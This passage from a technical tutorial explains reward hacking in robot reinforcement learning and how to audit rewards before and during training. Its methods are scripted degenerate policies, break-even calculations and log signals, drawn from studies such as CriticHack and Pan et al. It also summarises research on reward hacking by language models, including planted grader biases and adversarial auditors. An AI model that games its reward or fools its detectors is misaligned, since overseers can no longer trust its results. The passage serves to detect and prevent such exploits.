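SOLE-R1 gives the robot a reward proportional to its estimated progress at every step. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping but found the direct reward sufficient. But with a direct reward, the robot keeps collecting reward while it holds a position that only looks promising. Suppose the model scores a hovering hand at 60 out of 100 and a held cube at 100, and the robot gets no reward after a failed grasp. By the earlier break-even formula, grasping is worthwhile only if more than 60% of attempts succeed.

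SOLE-R1 also caps the estimate before converting it into a reward. With a cap of 60, hovering would earn as much as holding the cube, so the cap must be higher than any score an unfinished task can receive.

As with noisy distance readings, random errors in the score let a motionless robot collect reward if only increases count. With an error of 5 points per score, it collects about 560 points over 200 steps, compared with 100 for actually completing the task. Subtracting decreases in the score removes almost all of the motionless robot's reward.

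Errors that depend on the robot's pose are harder to remove, because the robot can learn which poses the model overrates. If it tries 1,000 poses whose scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most overrated pose will score about 16 points too high on average. When the score is the reward itself, the robot gets those extra points at every step it stays in the pose. When the score serves as a potential, as in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, the robot gains them only once and loses them when it leaves the pose or the episode ends.

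Checking for success at every step also gives the robot more chances to be rewarded by mistake. If the model wrongly labels 1% of frames as successes and the errors are independent, a robot that does nothing has an 87% chance of at least one false success in 200 steps. Requiring success in several consecutive frames removes most of these accidental successes, but the robot can still be rewarded for holding a pose that the model mistakes for success.

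### Training that opens the wrong drawer

A video reward can also teach a robot to perform the right action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated arm to open a middle drawer. Before fine-tuning, the arm succeeded in 17% of runs. In another 14%, it failed but pulled the partly open upper drawer further out.

They trained copies of this policy with different rewards. Two of the rewards came from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, published models that score robot videos. The comparison reward came from the simulator's record of task completion.

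| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The problem also occurred on a real arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures occurred 8% of the time before the extra training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's record. The success rate improved in every case, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

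Robometer gave an average score of 0.64 to successful runs and 0.61 to wrong-drawer failures, but only 0.32 across all runs, because most failures moved very little. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. If r is the score of a run and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each run by

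e^(r/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average for the runs it can replace. For the drawer, those are all the other runs.

The averages above imply a score of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every run received the average score for its type and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common without scoring higher than opening the right one, as long as it scores well above the other failures, which make up most of the robot's early attempts.

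The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy, how often it scores a successful run above a failed one, hid this problem. Robometer did so 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-drawer run, barely better than chance. The overall figure stayed high because most failures were easy to recognise.

*RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on videos of real robots. It found that more accurate reward models led to better-trained robots, and it treats progress on its benchmark as a useful guide. Higher accuracy helps in general, but the models may still misjudge exactly the failures that training makes more common.

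Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to predict correctly which of three arrangements Robometer would make worse in a second task, where the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. In that arrangement, training raised the share of runs that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%, and in the other two the share fell to zero. The same comparison of average scores gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

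Luo and colleagues tried two simple repairs, but neither worked. They subtracted the score that Robometer gave when the instruction named the wrong drawer, but the resulting score still ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. They also cancelled the reward whenever another object moved, but successful runs often nudged the other drawers and lost their reward too.

In the repair that worked, the simulator moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position after each run, and Robometer scored newly rendered frames. Success on the drawer task then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's record. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the arm stopped stacking the decoy, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

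This repair requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also opened the wrong drawer less often on the real arm. The repair removes only the credit for moving other objects. If the arm's hand is in a misleading position beside the correct drawer, the new frames show it in the same place, and the score stays too high.

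## How to test a proposed reward before training

A designer can find many of these faults before training by calculating the return for each degenerate policy, such as hovering, shuttling or falling over, and comparing it with the return for doing the task properly. These returns depend on the reward formula, the discount factor and the rules that end an episode, all of which the designer knows in advance.

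### A six-step procedure

1. Write a success measure that is separate from the reward and precise enough to put into code.
2. Script one reference behaviour and one degenerate policy for each known pattern: do nothing, hover, tap the object, shuttle, circle, end the episode at once, and stall just before success.
3. Compute the return of every script with the discount factor, time limit and terminal states that training will use.
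4. Require the reference behaviour to earn the most, by a clear margin.
5. Solve for the break-even point of each weight while holding the others fixed.
6. Drive the robot and its objects round closed loops and check that the total reward is not positive.

The success measure should cover requirements that the reward leaves out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

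Watching videos may not reveal such problems. In the same study, two of the researchers rated how fully robots completed their tasks. Their ratings agreed well with the official scores on tabletop tasks (rank correlation 0.78), but only weakly on care tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26), where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. A success measure should therefore use logged forces and speeds where the simulator provides them, and it should be tested on examples of success and failure. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of success checks for robots, notes that benchmarks report success rates far more often than the error rates of the checks that produce them.

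In most simulators, a designer can set the positions of the gripper and the cube directly at each step and call the reward function on each pair of successive states, so the scripts don't have to be working controllers. A script for hovering is then a few lines of code.

How well the test works depends on which behaviours the reference has to outscore. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a check that tested only whether a scripted expert received more reward than a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards written by a language model. A random policy is too easy to outscore, because a hovering arm would also do so under almost any reaching term.

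Degenerate scripts are more revealing. The same researchers wrote two for HumanoidBench, whose standard rewards for walking and crawling are meant to make a humanoid move forward at 1 m/s. One script made the humanoid hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned at least 75% of the standard reward. Of 67 learned policies, 9 also reached 75%, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural, a problem the two short scripts could have exposed without any training.

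A margin in reward units means little on its own, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. A better measure is the success rate at which attempting the task yields the same expected return as the best alternative, as in the earlier grasping example.

### A complete audit

Suppose the example arm must carry a cube to a goal 40 cm away. The designer drafts this reward for each step:

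(1 − tanh(10d)) + 10 × max(0, g − g′) − 0.5

Here d is the distance in metres from the fingertips to the centre of the cube, and g and g′ are the cube's distances from the goal before and after the step. The formula combines a reaching term, a one-sided progress term and a penalty for each step. When the cube reaches the goal, the arm receives a bonus of 15 and the episode ends. The episode also ends if the cube falls off the table, or after 200 steps. The discount factor is 0.99. The separate success measure requires the cube to stay still within half a centimetre of the goal for ten steps.

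The gripper starts 30 cm from the cube and approaches at 2 cm per step. The scripts are as follows:

- **Reference:** reach the cube in 15 steps, grip it in 5 and carry it to the goal in 40.
- **Hover:** stop 2 cm from the cube.
- **Tap:** alternate between hovering and touching the cube's side.
- **Shuttle:** grip the cube, then carry it 1 cm towards the goal and 1 cm back, repeatedly.
- **Circle:** grip the cube and carry it round a circle of 5 cm radius.
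- **Stall:** carry the cube to 1 cm from the goal and hold it there.
- **End at once:** push the cube off the table, which takes 20 steps in all.

All the figures in this audit are calculations, not experimental results. They count only reward collected within the 200 steps, and small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

| Behaviour | Reaching | Progress | Step cost | Bonus | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
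| Reference | 34.8 | 2.7 | −22.6 | 8.2 | 23.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0 | −43.3 | 0 | −42.9 |
| Hover | 61.6 | 0 | −43.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Tap | 63.4 | 0 | −43.3 | 0 | 20.1 |
| Shuttle | 76.1 | 3.4 | −43.3 | 0 | 36.3 |
| Circle | 76.1 | 2.4 | −43.3 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Stall | 76.1 | 2.7 | −43.3 | 0 | 35.5 |
| End at once | 7.0 | 0 | −9.1 | 0 | −2.1 |

The draft fails because shuttling has the highest return. The one-sided progress term seems the obvious cause, so the designer changes it to 10 × (g − g′), which penalizes retreat as much as it rewards approach. The return from shuttling falls from 36.3 to 32.9.

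That is still well above the reference, and stalling now has the highest return, at 35.5. The separate columns show that only 3.4 of the shuttling policy's return came from the progress term. Most of it came from the reaching term, which adds 1 at every step while the cube is in the gripper. The step penalty is only 0.5, so an arm holding the cube gains 0.5 per step until it finishes.

### Solving for the weights

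Once the progress term is repaired, the designer can check which single weight change would make the reference score highest. The arm can still stall by holding the cube until time runs out, or by finishing at the last moment and collecting the bonus as well. The weight ranges below make prompt delivery score higher than both kinds of stalling and the other scripts.

| Weight | Draft value | Range in which the reference earns the most |
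|---|---|---|
| Reaching term | 1 | 0.09 to 0.65 |
| Step cost | 0.5 | 0.85 to 1.43 |
| Success bonus | 15 | above 50 |

The reaching term and the step cost each have an upper and a lower limit because the arm can exploit the reward in two opposite ways. If the reward for being near the cube is too large, the arm gains by stalling. If it is too small, the step cost dominates, and the arm gains by pushing the cube off the table.

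Raising the bonus to 60 looks like the easiest repair. The reference then returns 47.7 and stalling 35.5. But this assumes that the arm never drops the cube. Suppose a failed attempt drops it off the table at step 40, halfway to the goal, for a return of 7.6. Gripping the cube and staying put returns 32.8, so carrying it breaks even at a success rate of

(32.8 − 7.6) / (47.7 − 7.6) = 63%.

Whether the repair works also depends on the discount factor. At 0.999, stalling earns more than delivering the cube, because holding it for the remaining 140 steps is worth 61.5 and the bonus only 56.5. Anyone who changes the discount factor has to repeat the audit.

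### A repair that opens another loophole

Changing the form of the reaching term looks more robust. The designer turns closeness into a potential, Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), and sets it to zero when the episode ends in success or a fall. The arm then receives almost no reward for waiting. The next table shows the returns after each successive change.

| Behaviour | Draft | Retreat charged | Reaching as a potential | Step cost removed |
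|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 23.1 | 23.1 | −11.7 | 10.9 |
| Do nothing | −42.9 | −42.9 | −43.3 | 0.0 |
| Hover | 18.3 | 18.3 | −43.2 | 0.1 |
| Tap | 20.1 | 20.1 | −43.2 | 0.1 |
| Shuttle | 36.3 | 32.9 | −43.1 | 0.2 |
| Circle | 35.2 | 33.2 | −42.8 | 0.5 |
| Stall | 35.5 | 35.5 | −40.5 | 2.8 |
| End at once | −2.1 | −2.1 | −9.1 | 0.0 |

Replacing the reaching term with a potential cuts the return from stalling by 76, but it makes pushing the cube off the table the best policy. Potential-based shaping can't correct the task reward, which now consists of the progress term, the step cost and the bonus. Those three terms alone already gave a higher return for ending the episode quickly than for succeeding slowly. The original reaching term had offset this by rewarding the arm for staying in the episode.

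The designer could add a penalty for dropping the cube. With a penalty of 20, pushing the cube off the table returns −25.5, and the reference has the higher return. Again assuming that failures happen at step 40, trying to carry the cube then breaks even at a success rate of 18%, which an untrained arm may not reach.

Removing the step cost works better. Discounting already rewards speed, since a bonus of 15 is discounted to 8.2 after 60 steps and 4.5 after 120. The reference now returns 10.9 and the best degenerate policy 2.8. An attempt that drops the cube halfway returns 1.5, so a policy that often fails still earns more by attempting the task than by doing nothing or hovering.

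The loop test reveals the same problems with less work. In one 20-step loop, the gripped cube moves 10 cm away from the goal and 10 cm back. The undiscounted total is +11 under the draft reward and +10 once retreat is penalized. It falls to about −10 when the closeness term becomes a potential, then rises to just below zero when the step penalty is removed. Standing still is the shortest loop, and under the draft it earns 0.5 per step while the arm holds the cube.

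A positive loop suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because a large bonus for finishing can outweigh the loop's reward and some tasks are meant to continue. The designer should leave correctly built potential-based terms out of the sum, since a negative potential can make the sum positive even when the loop is harmless.

### Published rewards that failed simple checks

Published rewards contain the same kinds of fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They examined ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a reason to look more closely.

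| Check | What it found, or an example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of for outcomes? | Clearly in 13 of 19 papers, for example for staying near the centre of the lane |
| Does it rank pairs of drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards paid more for a crash than for staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would cause |
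| Does training find loopholes? | No blatant cases, but one car kept to the middle of a race track when a better line existed |
| Is an outcome missing? | Example: passenger comfort |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Example: a collision penalty plus a penalty for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers for which they described the process |
| Does the paper fully describe the task and reward? | Only 1 of 10 did |

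The crash comparison requires only two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Any sensible person prefers the parked car, but the reward function ranks the crash higher if the reward for half a trip exceeds the collision penalty.

For the risk check, Knox and colleagues found the success rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same average reward. The formula is the same break-even one used for grasping. If a successful trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, the break-even rate is 50/60, or 83%. Driving would still earn more on average than staying parked even if the car crashed on one trip in seven.

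They converted each rate to kilometres per collision and compared it with human figures. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The human figure is a rough estimate, the crash rate for that age group multiplied by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, but the gap is so large that neither point makes much difference.

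Knox and colleagues summed the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting would usually favour the crash even more, since the penalty comes after the reward for progress. An audit meant to predict what training will favour should therefore use the discounted return.

Stricter collision penalties might prevent a car from ever learning to drive, because a car that still drives badly would earn more by staying parked. Similarly, a very large penalty for falling teaches a legged robot to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. With the second method, the designer should audit the final value, because it defines the task.

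### What happens when experts tune by trial and error

The usual alternative to an audit is to train a policy, watch it and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way. Booth and colleagues then studied the results of this trial and error in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The learner should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

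In one study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the best entries. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted one whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least one layout.

One participant set the reward at −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 per step, and a rough calculation shows that going back and forth between food and water earns less. If the two are nine steps apart, the learner can eat for about ten steps before thirst returns, for a total of 10. It then loses 9 on the walk to the water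 and gains 2.7 on the way back. That makes 3.7 in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and the real figure is lower because the learner often gets thirsty again on the way back.

Booth and colleagues traced most such mistakes to how participants thought about reward. Of the 30 participants, 83% described rating how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Computing the return of a scripted policy that drinks forever would have exposed this error.

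The layout also mattered. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards described the task correctly, but when they were in opposite corners only 47% did. A designer should therefore run the scripts from the hardest starting positions as well as the typical ones. The hardest positions aren't always obvious. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that searches for situations in which a driving reward might fail. It improved rewards faster than picking situations at random or picking those that looked difficult. In one case, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars on it.

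The second danger of trial and error is *overfitting*, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one algorithm that it works poorly with others. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the rewards under each setting by how well the trained policies did the task. The rankings barely agreed, scoring between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

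Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Each had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a discarded reward scored about 138,000 in total, while the same person's final choice scored about 1,000.

The evidence comes from one small grid world, and the participants worked under time pressure, but it suggests that a successful training run is a poor test of whether the reward is sound. An audit doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it can't overfit to one, but it also can't predict how fast an algorithm will learn. A designer who needs extra terms to speed up learning can keep them separate from the task reward, as Knox and colleagues and Booth and colleagues both recommend, and audit the sum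 of the task reward and the extra terms.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

The fourth step of the procedure compares the reference with each degenerate policy. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended this idea to any set of behaviours that a person can rank. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* compares the person's ranking with the order of the returns. If P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient without ties is

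(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, and the full formula adjusts for ties. Their example uses the driving returns above, plus a car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. This car's average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above a parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

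The measure needs no training and no "true" reward to compare with. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that two rewards that differ only in potential-based shaping get the same score when the behaviours start from the same states and the task never ends.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own score, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when a person's ranking is inconsistent or wrong.

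In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of video clips. Rewards tuned with the coefficient produced landings on the target pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for rewards tuned without it. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow, with participants adjusting their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

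The coefficient counts every pair equally, whereas training favours the single behaviour with the highest reward, so a reward can score well and still train the wrong behaviour. In the cube audit, if the designer states only that the reference is better than each of the seven degenerate policies, the draft reward ranks four pairs correctly and three incorrectly, for a score of 1/7, or 0.14. Penalising retreat leaves the score at 0.14. Turning closeness into a potential raises it to 5/7, or 0.71, but the policy that earns the most reward now pushes the cube off the table. A designer can use the coefficient to compare drafts, but should still reject any reward under which a degenerate policy beats the reference.

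### What the scripts miss

The final version of the cube reward passes the tests with all seven scripts, but it still has a loophole. The arm earns the bonus when the cube reaches the goal, even if the cube doesn't stop there. If the arm grips the cube and throws it so that it passes through the goal after 30 steps, the bonus is worth 11.1 and the progress 3.1. The return is therefore 14.2, compared with 10.9 for carrying the cube. The throw fails the separate success measure because the cube never comes to rest.

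The designer can fix this by giving the bonus only after the cube has stayed at the goal for ten steps, which lowers the reference's return to 10.1 and the throw's to at most 3.1. But the designer has to think of throwing first. The seven patterns come from past failures and don't include it, just as a list written before anyone had seen an arm flip a Lego brick would probably have left out flipping. The designer can extend the list by working out the quickest way to trigger each reward term without completing the task.

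Other behaviours are hard to script. A designer can suspect that a humanoid might thrash its legs or shuffle along on its hips without being able to write down the joint movements. Placing the robot's body by hand can also produce states that the physics would never allow, and it won't reveal errors in the simulator, because the simulator never computes the movement.

Policies from earlier training runs can fill part of this gap. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) collected varied behaviour from learners partly trained on different rewards. A designer can compute in seconds what those recorded runs would earn under the new reward. This check finds only exploits that resemble something an earlier policy did.

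Recorded runs are even more useful when a vision model supplies the reward, because a script can't predict how the model will score an image. Luo and colleagues predicted wrong-drawer failures by comparing average scores, which requires only runs of the starting policy, each labelled by outcome and scored with the proposed reward. The check took 120 to 512 runs, few enough for a person to label by watching the videos, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It can predict only failures that the starting policy already makes and someone has thought to label.

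The audit record should list what the designer tried. *HERALD* (2026), which tests rewards for language models that search for information, builds pairs of good and bad answers and checks which answer in each pair the reward scores higher. It warns that reporting zero successful attacks overstates certainty unless the report also gives the number of cases in which an attack was possible. For the cube, "seven scripts from one starting position, with throwing added later" would be a better summary than "no exploits found" because it shows the next designer what is left to test.

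## Finding exploitation during training, and what passing the tests shows

Scripted tests cover only the behaviours a designer has thought of. A policy produces far more behaviours during training, so a designer who logs the right quantities can catch exploits that no test covers.

### Signals in the training logs

Dharna and colleagues include an account from a team that was training groups of units to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the units were learning to win. When they watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the learner controlled them. The game's own program then took over and fought competently.

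The next table lists six signals that would expose the main degenerate policies. The figures come from the example arm and walking robot.

| What to log | Intended behaviour | Degenerate policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return and success rate | Both rise | Hovering: return climbs to 69.5, success stays at zero |
| Share of positive reward from the closeness term | 76% when carrying the cube to its goal | Stalling just before the goal: 97% |
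| Steps within 3 cm of the cube without contact force | About 6 of 60 | Hovering: 186 of 200 |
| Path length divided by net displacement | 1 for a straight walk | Circling at a radius of 0.5 m: 19 |
| Reversals of direction | 0 | Shuttling: 199 in 200 steps |
| Episode length | About 60 steps | Falling at once: 1 step; waiting: 200 steps |

These figures are hard to interpret without a reference run. The closeness term supplies most of the reward even when the arm completes the task, so a rule that flags any dominant term would raise a false alarm. Noise in the position readings also produces false reversals, so the program should ignore movements smaller than the measurement error.

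Mean episode length can hide a problem. If 70% of episodes end in an immediate fall and 30% run to the time limit, the mean is 61 steps, almost the length of a successful walk. A histogram of episode lengths would show the two groups.

A rising return with no success can also mean that the robot is still learning, or that the success measure is at fault. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined more than ten robot policies in simulation and found that the simulator often ejected objects that the robot had placed correctly. In one case, a can went from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one physics step while the robot was not touching it. The paper's software flags such jumps, replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulation setting changed.

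Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, automated several checks of this kind. One detector compares the ratio of training reward to true reward with its value in normal episodes. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards falls by more than 0.5. Others look for unusual sequences of actions or implausible scores. The tests covered games, grid worlds and four simulated walking or running robots. On expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the exploits.

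The first two detectors need a measure of the true reward, which designers often lack. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common exploits are. If half of the labelled episodes were exploits, the published figures imply a false alarm on 23% of the normal ones. At that rate, about five out of six alarms would be false in a training run where only 5% of episodes exploit the reward.

### Short training runs as a search for exploits

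Reinforcement learning favors any behavior that raises the return, so short training runs can be used to search for exploits. The designer trains several policies for a fraction of the planned time, varying the random seed, the algorithm and the starting positions, and first examines episodes that have a high return but fail the success measure. Starting some episodes with the cube already in the gripper helps reveal exploits that occur late in the task, such as stalling.

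The designer can also search for exploits directly by adding a large penalty for passing the success measure. Training then favors the failing behavior that earns the most reward. In the cube audit, such a run could in principle have found the throw.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used a similar idea on language models. They trained one model to find weaknesses in a fixed, learned reward while a second, the auditor, learned to recognize the exploits. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. A designer might try the same with a reward that scores robot videos, although video exploits may look less alike than written ones.

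A few clean runs are weak evidence that a reward can't be exploited. If each run has a 20% chance of finding an exploit, there is a 33% chance that five runs all miss it, and the designer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even ten clean runs are compatible with an exploit that turns up in a quarter of runs.

*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs of language models on coding problems. A model's initial rate of exploiting the reward was not enough to predict when exploitation would take hold, because the training settings and chance also mattered. A predictor built from these records made more accurate forecasts than those based on five real runs with the same settings.

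Designers should test their alarms as well as their rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a language model that grades answers, so that researchers can see when exploitation starts. The models being trained discovered a bias sooner when it was more entangled with the legitimate reward. For the walking robot, a designer could deliberately stop penalizing retreat in one trial run, then see whether the reversal count raises an alarm and how long that takes.

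### Video review and checks that become targets

Watching the robot often reveals exploits that don't show up in reward statistics, but nobody can watch every episode. A vision model can screen thousands of episodes, and people can then review the ones it flags. They also need to watch a random sample of the rest to estimate how many exploits the model misses. Two camera angles and a display of contact force would have revealed that the simulated hand only appeared to grasp its object.

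Any check becomes less reliable once the designer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a video check wrongly passes 5% of faulty policies. If a designer trains 20 faulty policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With 40 policies, the chance is 87%. Selection alone can produce this result, even if no policy was trained to fool the check.

The problem is worse when the check feeds into the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, warn that a policy will then optimize against the detector, so the detector has to withstand adversarial attack. It is safer to keep one check out of both training and selection, preferably one that uses a different sensor, such as a scale under the goal position for the arm. If the designer revises the reward after each failure on the final check, that check gradually becomes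 a target too.

### Why a proxy is rarely safe for every policy

Passing every script, short run and video review can't prove a reward safe, and the theory of Skalse and colleagues shows why. They call two rewards *hackable* if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Two rewards don't count as hackable merely because one ranks two policies equally while the other ranks one of them higher.

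Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the proxy reward is higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen.

Small differences in the true values can matter just as much. If the proxy gives 1 for each room cleaned and the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the rewards are unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, they are hackable, because the proxy gives more for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth 2.5 together.

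In this example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but most learned policies involve chance and can change by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. For each reward function, some direction of change in these weighted visit totals raises the return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

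Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps, because Skalse and colleagues prove in their second theorem that such a list always allows a proxy that is unhackable but neither equivalent to the true reward nor worthless. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem: the visit totals of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose there are only two policies and the true reward ranks the first higher. A proxy must then either rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or rate them equally, which leaves nothing to learn from it.

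The cube audit has only eight behaviours, the reference and seven degenerate scripts, so a designer can check the proxy on all of them. The result doesn't extend to a neural network, which can produce behaviours between and beyond the scripts. Even a finite set can be too large to test. A grid of 25 cells with four actions per cell has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. But if a robot only chooses among 20 prepared movements, the designer can run them all.

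The definition counts a proxy as hackable if a very good policy scores badly on it, even if training would never find that policy. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, whereas a robot's position is continuous. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their result rules out a general certificate of safety, but does not show how likely a given robot is to exploit its reward.

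### Abrupt changes in more capable policies

A reward can also pass its tests with one policy and fail with a more capable one. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. Some of the rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in too few places.

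In the best-known case, a learner controlled cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small neural networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp.

When the reward is average speed, stopping a car on the ramp can score higher than letting it merge. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 m/s, and letting one more join would bring all 21 cars to 28 m/s. If the extra car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s, even though that car never arrives.

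The larger networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability grew. In four of these cases, it fell abruptly when the policy switched to a different strategy, so a designer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning.

Other improvements had similar effects. When the cars could control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. With one Riverraid reward, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, so a short test run could have ended before the decline. A robot designer should therefore repeat the tests after installing a larger network, faster motor control or better sensors.

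In another version of Riverraid, however, larger networks did better on the true score as well as on the proxy, which rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Some policies still exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, much as a walking robot can collect its alive bonus by standing still.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the true reward collapsed, so a good correlation offered little protection. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how differently they acted from a trusted one. One detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than a good one 89% of the time in one traffic test but only 45% of the time in the pandemic test, compared with 50% for guessing. Each test included only 10 to 23 policies, so these rates are rough.

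None of the four simulations involved a robot, but Skalse and colleagues mention a robot example from 2021. An improved training method taught the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to cartwheel, and the runner outperformed earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Later work has identified factors besides capability. In *SimHack*'s coding experiments, giving the learner easy problems before hard ones made exploitation worse, and more attempts per problem made it start sooner. Using the paper's predictor to order the problems and spot risky ones made exploitation start 96.6% later. Designers often train walking robots on easy ground first, so the effect of ordering is worth testing in robots, although it may be specific to language models.

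### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can penalize behaviour that differs too much from a trusted reference policy, which restricts the robot without requiring a list of every policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derived such a penalty from their definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward correlates with the true reward only in situations that the reference policy encounters.

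If r is that correlation, the improvement in true reward over the reference policy is at least

(1/r) × [improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

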